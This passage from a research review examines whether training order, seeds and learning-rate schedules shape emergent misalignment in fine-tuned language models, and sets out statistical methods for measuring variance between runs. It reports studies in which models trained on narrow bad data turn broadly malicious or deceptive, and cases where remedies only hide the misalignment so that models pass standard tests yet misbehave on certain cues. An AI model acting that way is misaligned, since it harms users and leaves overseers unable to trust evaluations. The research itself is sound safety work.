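Early stopping has two limits. It didn't work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared on average after 39% of the fall in training loss, and no run could keep 90% of its progress without becoming misaligned. It may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave Qwen3-235B instructions that encouraged malice or insecure code, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the model trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version.

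### Different schedules, much the same result

If emergent misalignment depends strongly on the path training takes, some learning-rate schedules might produce a model that learns the narrow task equally well but behaves better elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a model.

They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They also varied how long the learning rate took to rise at the start. To compare the runs, they used a measure called the maximum score difference:

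$$D = \max_{A,B:\; L_A < L_B} (s_A - s_B)$$

Here $L$ is a run's loss on the financial data, and $s$ is its alignment score on other questions, from 0 to 100. The measure is the largest amount by which run A's alignment score exceeds the other run's, among pairs in which A has the lower loss. A large value would mean that some schedule had taught the model the bad financial advice better while harming its alignment on other questions less.

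The largest difference in harmlessness between schedules was 15.7 points on 24 questions about harmful behaviour, but it fell to 9.6 points with 50 questions, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320. On 200 general questions, the largest difference was about 4 points. Taking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect of noise, so the small difference on the full 320 questions is good evidence that the schedules mattered little. A run's loss on the financial data predicted its alignment much better than its schedule did. On the 320 questions, loss had a correlation of 0.75 with harmlessness and 0.84 with general alignment, so runs with lower loss tended to behave worse.

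Zhang and colleagues' result is the best evidence against path dependence in emergent misalignment, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same trained assistant. They varied the step size but not the order of the examples, so the result doesn't rule out an order effect. They also note that the runs could have reached different solutions that all cause misalignment.

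Zhang and colleagues found no better solution at the same loss, which may be compatible with early stopping reducing misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But they measured how insecure the model's code was, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared losses. A model's code may be about as insecure as it will get while its loss is still falling. If so, stopping early or taking smaller steps would help by limiting how far the loss falls.

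### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could learn to give bad financial advice without changing in any other way. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than this narrow solution because the broad one is more efficient and more stable.

A model with two weights shows how this can make the schedule irrelevant. Let $b$ be the strength of a change that makes all advice worse, and $n$ the strength of a change that affects only financial advice. Suppose the narrow change has less effect for the same weight, so that the loss on the financial data is

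$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + 0.2n - 1)^2$$

The broad solution $b=1, n=0$ and the narrow solution $b=0, n=5$ both have zero loss. But if both weights start at zero, each gradient step moves $b$ five times as far as $n$. Training ends near $b=0.96, n=0.19$ under any schedule that lets it converge, and the model gives bad advice on nearly everything. If the developer adds a penalty on $b$, training ends at the narrow solution instead.

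Something similar seems to work in real models. Paulo and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that penalizing changes to the model's output distribution can produce narrow misalignment without broad misalignment. They also cite a later comparison of several methods, none of which fully separated the two. A narrow solution therefore seems to exist, but ordinary training is biased against it. If that bias is strong enough, the training path will make little difference.

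### How alike the runs are

Most of these experiments freeze the original model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The seed then sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing the seed changes much less than a new pretraining run would.

Paulo and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each bad example influenced misalignment, then removed some of the examples. They trained 12 adapters on each filtered dataset, combining four sets of starting weights with three shuffles. Removing a random 20% of the bad career advice barely changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

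The influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on bad car advice, and some were negative on career and education advice. So which examples matter most depends mainly on the model and much less on the seed.

The original model's activations are even a good guide to which prompts will draw misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran test prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how close their activations were to the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, which would be hard to explain if each run spread misalignment to an arbitrary set of topics. However, Li and colleagues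 averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best, so misalignment on any single prompt is less predictable than this correlation suggests.

Fine-tuning on different data can lead to different kinds of misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from aligned answers. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Changing the format of the data, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

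Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found more agreement in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, though they studied only advice. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the outputs of the financial model's top five heads with those from the same heads in the original model cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13%. All three training runs used the same seed, so we don't know whether another seed would involve the same heads.

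### One score can hide several behaviours

Even if two seeds give the same misalignment rate, the models may misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It leaves out test items from the same field as the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

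$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the model has moved half of the way from its starting rate to 100%.

They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and also tested all 104 resulting models on the original eight questions. Over a thousand pairs of fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they tested the same model on different samples of items. Deception was the behaviour that most often showed the largest difference. For example, fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics left the average rate on the original questions at zero but raised deception by 0.31.

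These pairs differed in model, dataset or both, and Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination. Two seeds of one recipe would probably be more alike, but equal scores would not be enough to establish that. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, models with equal refusal rates could be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The small differences that Zhang and colleagues found are also in average scores, so particular behaviours could differ more.

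### Misaligned, realigned and misaligned again

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misaligned model can recover, and whether its earlier training affects how it responds to later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. In a second experiment, they trained on the safe answers first, then the risky advice, then the safe answers again.

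At first, recovery looked almost immediate and lasting. Misalignment rose sharply in the first phase, fell after only about 40 safe examples, and stayed low even when the risky advice returned.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again in the third phase, so the immunity had depended on the difference in length. They conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappeared too, but give no figure for how much remained. They report no repeat runs with other seeds, so it is unclear how much the cycles vary by chance.

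There is better evidence that realignment itself works. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with one kind of data, such as bad medical advice, then trained them on good examples of another, such as summaries of financial texts. Almost any kind of good data brought the misalignment rate close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts.

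A model whose misalignment rate has fallen close to zero may still differ from the original. Rao and colleagues measured recovery with the original eight questions, which can miss a rise in deception. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some remedies only hid the misalignment, so models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. A better test would be to take a realigned model and a copy that had never been misaligned, give both the same safe training, and count how many bad examples it takes to misalign each. If the realigned model needed fewer, its earlier misalignment would have had a lasting effect that the usual score doesn't detect.

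## Do later stages erase the effects of earlier ones?

How long the effect of an early training stage lasts depends largely on two processes. Forgetting, in which new data overwrites what the model learned before, gives later stages more influence. Loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network worse at learning anything new, should give more influence to earlier stages.

Suppose training on A leaves the one-weight model at 0, and the model then takes 50 plain steps on B, whose loss is lowest at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so only 0.5% of A's effect is left. If earlier training had made the weight ten times harder to move, each step would remove only a hundredth of the distance, and 61% would be left.

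### Overwriting and stiffening

A fairly short final stretch of training can outweigh the much longer training before it, as *Pythia* (2023) showed with a family of open models whose training order is public. The experiment repeated the last 7% of pretraining from a saved checkpoint, using the same text except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. On one test of gender bias, this turned a 6.9-billion-parameter model's preference for stereotyped pronouns into a preference against them. However, the experiment changed the content of the data, not its order.

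Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether earlier training can instead make it harder for a model to learn later. They trained small models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

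In the larger models, practice on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but eventually every model got slower at learning it. The decline began straight after the first cycle for models with 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for a model with 83 million. The researchers fitted a formula for when it begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline, and $P$ is the number of parameters outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling a model's size therefore increases the number of tokens before the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the formula had 314 million parameters. But it roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and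 colleagues, in which 1-billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

The abrupt switches between languages can't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because three of the models also lost it when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. Leftover optimiser memory can't fully explain it either, because the researchers cleared that memory before each language. They also measured weight size, the number of nearly inactive neurons and the behaviour of attention heads, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

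I doubt loss of plasticity protects early dispositions much. The changes in this experiment were mostly a percent or two, and a network that has become slow to learn can still forget what it learned earlier.

### A record in the activations

A later stage can change a model's behaviour without removing every sign of earlier ones. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people, in sequence. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not use what it already knew about the person. Afterwards they asked the model a new kind of question about the same strings and recorded its activations.

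The average activations for the six sets fell along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell strings in the first set from strings in the last with over 90% accuracy, even on strings it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, that set's average moved to the recent end of the line. When they mixed all six sets from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

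The record was hard to remove. After 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, even though by then the model had trained on every set equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its predictions depend only on the sum $u+v$, with the loss

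$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(u+v-1)^2$$

Both weights always have the same gradient, so training moves them by the same amount and never changes $u-v$. One model could end at $u=0.5, v=0.5$ and another at $u=1, v=0$. They would make identical predictions, but anyone who looked at the weights could tell them apart.

The trace of training order was much weaker for individual examples. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak signal.

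Krasheninnikov and colleagues further fine-tuned a model to identify which of two training stages a string came from, and it did so with about 80% accuracy. This shows that the model itself can use this information, but they do not claim that models normally do.

### Recognising a model by its training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language models memorise later training text most strongly, but the order of earlier text remains faintly detectable. They named this pattern after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and written on again, and used it to test whether one model descends from another.

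The test takes many texts $x_i$ from the original model's training data, along with the step $t_i$ at which each one appeared, and computes a rank correlation:

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability the suspect model gives to a text, and $\mu_0$ is the probability an unrelated model gives to it. Including $\mu_0$ corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data, a model with no connection to that training run should show no correlation.

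The correlations in related models were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts even correlations this small can be distinguished from chance. A correlation of 0.01 over a million texts is about ten standard errors from zero. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, chance would produce a correlation as strong as the one observed at most once in 100 million tries. In three of the six exceptions, the fine-tuning that hid the model's origin had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text.

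The order in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model first saw its training data was still detectable after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. The same test showed that a popular Pythia model, labelled as trained on deduplicated text, had almost certainly trained on the original text.

The earlier Pythia paper concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, which seems to contradict this finding. It counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised passages per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if they were scattered evenly over the run. If models memorised later text better, these passages would have clustered towards the end of training.

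These results are compatible because exact recall is pass-or-fail, and a tiny increase in probability will rarely turn a fail into a pass. The Pythia result matters more to a developer worried about a model reciting private text, because it means that moving the text to the start of training won't prevent this. The Pythia paper still suggests putting such text early, so that the developer can notice the problem before the run ends.

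Training order is also much harder to detect in the text a model generates than in its probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled 19.2 million tokens from a Pythia checkpoint and compared them with the order of its first 100,000 training batches. The median p-value was 0.0003. After 43,000 more training steps, it was 0.29, which is not statistically significant.

Traces of the most recent data are easier to find. The OLMo 2 developers trained copies of a model on different shuffles of the same last 50 billion tokens, about 1% of pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that 640 tokens of output usually gave fairly good evidence of which copy had written them, although the strength of the evidence varied a lot. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) also found that text can reveal which model wrote it even when the models differ only in their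 random seeds. Writing style is part of a model's behaviour, but models can differ in style without differing in refusals or values.

### Which source came first?

Sweeney used the bracket, which predicts how swapping two sources moves the weights, to infer training order from finished models. He trained a model on two sources in both orders, with one plain SGD step per source, and checked which finished model lay further along the bracket. This identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases (92%) across four language models.

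The method requires the starting model, both finished models and the two candidate sources. It did no better than guessing on three of the four language models when it had only one of the finished models.

Sweeney then trained both models for up to 16 more steps on a third source. Among runs that began with a clear trace, the median share of the trace remaining was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. In a few runs the trace reversed direction, so the method would have given the wrong answer.

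This fading is much faster than in the activation experiments, but the original training was also much lighter, with one step on each source instead of five full passes. Sweeney's measure also covers only one direction in weight space, so the two models may have stayed just as far apart while the difference between them moved into other directions.

### When starting conditions stop mattering

A model's random starting weights are set before it trains on any data. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how long these weights continue to affect image classifiers by varying their overall size and comparing the finished networks.

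With plain SGD and a low learning rate, every network got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. The gap was about four points with the Adam optimiser, and it disappeared with a standard, well-tuned training recipe.

Das and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on the total amount of regularisation and not on the number of passes. The simplest kind is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They measure its accumulated strength as

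$$T = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$. In the two-weight model, weight decay would shrink the leftover difference $u-v$ to about $e^{-T}$ of its original size. That is 39% for $T=0.94$ and 1% for $T=4.7$. The image networks behaved similarly. At $T=0.94$ the size of the starting weights still changed test accuracy by 17.4 points, and at $T=4.7$ by less than one.

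Training can erase the effect of the starting weights' size without erasing the effect of the seed. Weight decay can shrink a leftover difference that doesn't affect the loss, but it won't necessarily bring together two runs that have settled in different loss basins. The researchers studied only image networks, and the evidence from language models suggests that the seed can have lasting effects. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained language model is already biased toward certain tokens because of its seed, and that these biases remain detectable throughout training.

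### When a hidden record changes behaviour

Most of these traces have no known effect on dispositions. But models that behave alike may still respond differently to later training, as Lu and colleagues found with refusals.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, because its models had trained on the same data in different orders. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. The researchers fine-tuned five base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages that covered general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then used the same procedure on every model to unlearn the refusals.

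In 13 of 15 combinations of base model and unlearning method, refusals disappeared most slowly when the model had learned them last. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the simplest unlearning method, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 2.9 when the refusal stage came last and by 14.9 when it came first. Some pairs of models made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps. With only one model trained for each order, chance may explain some of the differences, but it probably doesn't explain a pattern that recurs across five base models.

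This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure reduces later forgetting. Their later training was on an unrelated subject, whereas unlearning trains the model directly against the behaviour.

The simplest unlearning method raises the loss on the chosen data instead of lowering it, and this can magnify a tiny difference between models. In the one-weight example, the two orders of A and B left the weight at 0.505 and 0.495. Each unlearning step on B multiplies the gap by 1.1, so 50 steps widen it from 0.01 to about 1.2. Ordinary training on B would have shrunk it. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models. Ideally, an unlearned model would behave as if it had never trained on the removed data. But if the same procedure makes two models diverge, at most one of them can end up close to that ideal.

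Order also affected how much the models unlearned. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a Llama model one refusal and two differently worded harmful answers for each of 40 unsafe prompts, using all six orders. They then made the model unlearn one of the harmful wordings. In two of the orders, the other wording also became much less likely. In the other four it survived, so a developer who tested only the unlearned wording would have wrongly concluded that the harmful behaviour was gone.

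## How can the order-sensitivity of a disposition be measured?

To show that training order changes a disposition, a researcher has to show that models trained in different orders differ more than models trained in the same order. This requires repeated runs, which many studies omit. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes before repeating any runs. When they then trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range was wider than any of those differences, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

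A researcher might want to know whether a model refuses harmful requests more often when its safety data comes last in pretraining than when it comes first.

### Choosing what to vary

The researcher should cross order with the pretraining seed by training every seed in both orders. This will show whether safety-last does better than the other order with one seed but worse with another. Post-training seeds are nested within base models, so each finished base model gets its own set of post-training runs, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. Nesting separates the effect of the pretraining run from the effect of the later shuffle.

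To compare two training orders, both runs need to use the same documents, the same number of times, over the same number of steps. They also need the same learning-rate schedule and the same handling of the optimiser's state. Even then, the data that comes last usually gets the smallest updates, because the learning rate falls towards the end. A second pair of runs at a constant learning rate would show how much of the effect comes from the falling learning rate.

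The order of documents within each block of data should change with the seed. Otherwise, the result might be due to one particular arrangement of documents rather than to placing the safety data last.

Researchers comparing two bodies of text often fix the order instead of varying it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, recommend this because data seen recently in training has a stronger influence on a model. Fixing the seed isn't enough to fix the order, so they also fix how the text is split into tokens and how long the training sequences are, and their loading code gives the same order on any number of processors. For unfinished runs, they advise comparing checkpoints at the same fraction of training, since models improve as the learning rate drops. A fixed order makes a comparison repeatable, but as Sweeney points out, it gives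 no estimate of how much the result would change under another shuffle.

It also helps to write down the predictions and the rules for interpreting the results before training starts, because a study that measures eight behaviours with two judges has many opportunities to find a large difference by chance. Chang and colleagues wrote theirs down in advance for their main experiments.

### Finding the noise floor

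Researchers should repeat at least one run with its original seed to measure how much variation comes from the hardware alone. Chang and colleagues found that models pretrained from the same seed were only slightly more alike than models pretrained from different seeds. Post-training with the same seed isn't exactly repeatable either, so researchers should measure this variation separately for each stage.

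A same-seed rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Chang and colleagues checked that their starting weights matched the released ones exactly and that the data order matched too.

The noise floor also shows whether a reproduction has failed. Before their large runs, Chang and colleagues repeated a released 150-million-parameter run and set a tolerance of 1% for its prediction error on 11 test sets, but the largest gap was 4.7%. They then trained the same model again for part of the run. Their two runs differed from each other by about as much as the first differed from the original, or more, so the tolerance was probably too strict for the hardware noise. But they made this comparison only after the check failed, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

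### Branching from a shared checkpoint

If full pretraining runs cost too much, a researcher can copy one checkpoint and train each copy on data in a different order, as Lu and colleagues did with safety text. The copies should include the optimiser state, since AdamW's next steps depend on it.

Branching also reduces noise, because whatever is peculiar to the shared checkpoint affects both copies and mostly cancels. If single runs have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the results of two branches correlate at $\rho$, the difference between them has variance

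$$\text{Var}(y_A - y_B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this is a fifth of the variance for two unrelated runs.

Ten pairs of branches from one checkpoint measure the effect of order precisely, but only for that pretraining run. Order might have a different effect in another run, so a few branches from each of several runs are better. Branching also tests only the order of the data after the split.

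### Training seeds and decoding seeds

"Seed" can also refer to the random choices a finished model makes as it writes an answer. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much these decoding seeds affect refusals. Four finished models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which set how random the choice of words is. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers.

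Between 5% and 12% of requests still produced different labels at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token. Larsen attributes this to hardware rounding and inconsistent judging. At a temperature of 1, a single answer from a Llama model matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because it is unclear whether the model should refuse them.

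The share of requests that get more than one label depends on how many times the researcher repeats each request. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 64% chance of giving at least one other answer in 20 tries. A refusal rate for each request doesn't have this problem and is more useful for comparing models.

Larsen never retrained a model, so these figures don't measure the effect of training seeds. The measured spread between training runs always includes some decoding noise, which is easy to mistake for an effect of training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports decoding variation and variation between training runs separately for mathematics tests. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points when fixed checkpoints were re-tested with new decoding seeds, and 0.3 points across three training runs. Decoding alone could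 produce a spread that small, so it is not evidence that the three models differed.

### Splitting the variance

The opening section wrote a run's behaviour as an average for its training order plus a random deviation. With nested seeds, the researcher can split that deviation into parts. Let $y$ be the refusal rate from one complete evaluation of one model:

$$y = \mu + D_i + R_{ij} + P_{ijk} + \varepsilon$$

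Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $D_i$ the effect of data recipe $i$, $R_{ij}$ the effect of a pretraining run, $P_{ijk}$ the effect of a post-training seed, and $\varepsilon$ the luck of the sampled answers. If these are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_D + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

Suppose there are $b$ runs per recipe and $c$ post-training seeds per run. The researcher computes four variances: between repeated evaluations of one model ($V_{\text{eval}}$), between models from the same run ($V_{\text{post}}$), between the averages of runs on the same recipe ($V_{\text{run}}$), and between the averages of recipes ($V_{\text{recipe}}$). Each average still contains some noise from the levels below it, which has to be subtracted:

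$$\hat\sigma^2_P = V_{\text{post}} - V_{\text{eval}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_R = V_{\text{run}} - \frac{V_{\text{post}}}{c}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_D = V_{\text{recipe}} - \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{b}$$

For example, three pretraining runs of one recipe, with two post-training seeds each, might give refusal rates of 70% and 74%, 80% and 84%, and 75% and 79%. The variance within each pair is 8. The run averages are 72, 82 and 77, with a variance of 25. Each average covers two seeds, so the estimated variance due to the pretraining run is 25 − 8/2 = 21. If repeated evaluations of one model have a variance of 2, the estimated variance due to the post-training seed is 8 − 2 = 6, so the pretraining run matters much more here than the post-training seed.

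This arithmetic works when every recipe has the same number of runs and every run has the same number of seeds. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which splits the disagreement between language models scoring the same texts into components, notes that in its balanced design such simple estimates match those of REML, a standard statistical method. With few runs, an estimate can be negative, which usually means that the component is too small to detect.

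Two orders picked by the researcher need different treatment from recipes drawn from a large collection. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two orders' averages, $m_A - m_B$, and the variances give its error bar.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more prompts or repeated answers shrinks random error but not the error that comes from the choice of temperature or scoring method. Researchers can address this by repeating the analysis with another judge or temperature and reporting both results. Chang and colleagues repeated theirs with a second judge, and models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

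### Comparing prompt by prompt

Two models can refuse equally often but on different prompts, so researchers should compare refusal rates on each prompt as well as the averages. Testing all models on the same prompts also makes the comparison of averages more precise. Some prompts draw more refusals from every model, and subtracting one model's result from another's cancels that shared effect.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the gap between their scores must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the results aren't paired by problem. Pairing them lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

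Using fewer prompts saves money but can make the measurement less precise. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points with all 10,042 questions and 2.06 points with 100 questions selected to represent the full test.

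The correlation between two models' refusal rates, prompt by prompt, needs a correction for noise. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the rate measured from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 points. Two identical models would therefore correlate at less than 1. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation $r$ by the highest value that the noise allows:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

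Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. To estimate a reliability, Chang and colleagues split a model's 20 answers to each prompt into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the rates from the two halves. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of all 20 answers together is $2h/(1+h)$.

Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.80 for both models. The reliability is then 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. Two identical models would be expected to correlate at roughly that level. If the models correlate with each other at 0.72, the corrected value is 0.72/0.89 = 0.81. About a third of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from having only 20 answers.

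The correction removes only the noise that comes from sampling answers. If a judge makes the same mistake on both models' answers, the error still affects the correlation, so Chang and colleagues also labelled some answers by hand.

Luck also affects the results when researchers pick the prompts that work best on one model. Some of those prompts will have done well partly by chance, and so will seem to work less well on any other model. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using half of the answers to choose the prompts and the other half to measure how well they worked.

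Measuring an order effect requires multiple training runs for each order, however many prompts are used. A test over thousands of prompts may show clearly that two models differ, but with only one model per order, the difference could still be due to chance in training. Error bars for an order effect should therefore be based on the variation between runs with the same order.

### Plotting every run

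An average over several training runs can fail to describe any of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran one recipe three times and got an average score of 73.8, but two runs scored near 76 and the third scored below 69. They suspect the low score reflects an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, though three runs are too few to tell. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 3% and 10% for the other two, but all three reasoned in Greek and at about the same length.

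Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a small Qwen model with random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, which was enough to see clear clusters in the scores. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every model scored close to zero because it had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher.

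Scoring each answer as right or wrong can create false clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss, which varies smoothly, and still found two groups. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001.

The average score across runs can rise because every run gets slightly better or because fewer runs fail. If putting safety data last raises average refusal from 70% to 80% by preventing a few very bad runs, a developer might do just as well by testing each run and discarding the bad ones.

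A few runs may miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, three runs will show no failures 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Timing can also create apparent clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that some abilities appear suddenly, at unpredictable points in training. Two runs may therefore look very different at one checkpoint only because one has already acquired the ability. Plotting several late checkpoints for each run would reveal this.

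### How many runs are enough

Sweeney gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed on each side of a comparison:

$$n \geq \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between the two averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test falsely indicates a gap in 5% of cases where there is none, and detects a real gap of size $\Delta$ in 80% of cases.

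In Chang and colleagues' study, a single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from its recipe's true average by 3.44 points. Suppose two recipes' true averages differ by 3.5 points, about the standard deviation between the recipes' averages. The formula gives 15.7 × (3.44/3.5)² ≈ 15.2, so the comparison needs 16 models per recipe. If the difference were only 1.75 points, it would need 61 per recipe.

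Those 16 models have to come from 16 pretraining runs. Extra post-training seeds reduce only part of the error, because with $a$ runs and $c$ post-training seeds per run, the average has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_R}{a} + \frac{\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{ac}$$

The table compares three ways of getting six models for one recipe. It assumes that the 3.44-point error divides between pretraining run and post-training seed in the 32-to-19 ratio that Chang and colleagues estimated. The compute figures are for their 1-billion-parameter models, which took about 745 GPU-hours per pretraining run and 30 per post-training run.

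| Six models from | Error of the average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six post-training seeds | 2.9 points | 925 |
| Three pretraining runs, two seeds each | 1.8 points | 2,415 |
| Six pretraining runs, one seed each | 1.4 points | 4,650 |

For a fixed budget, the best number of post-training seeds per pretraining run is about four, the square root of $(745/30) \times (19/32)$. If the pretraining runs already exist, it is better to use as many different runs as possible before adding seeds to any of them.

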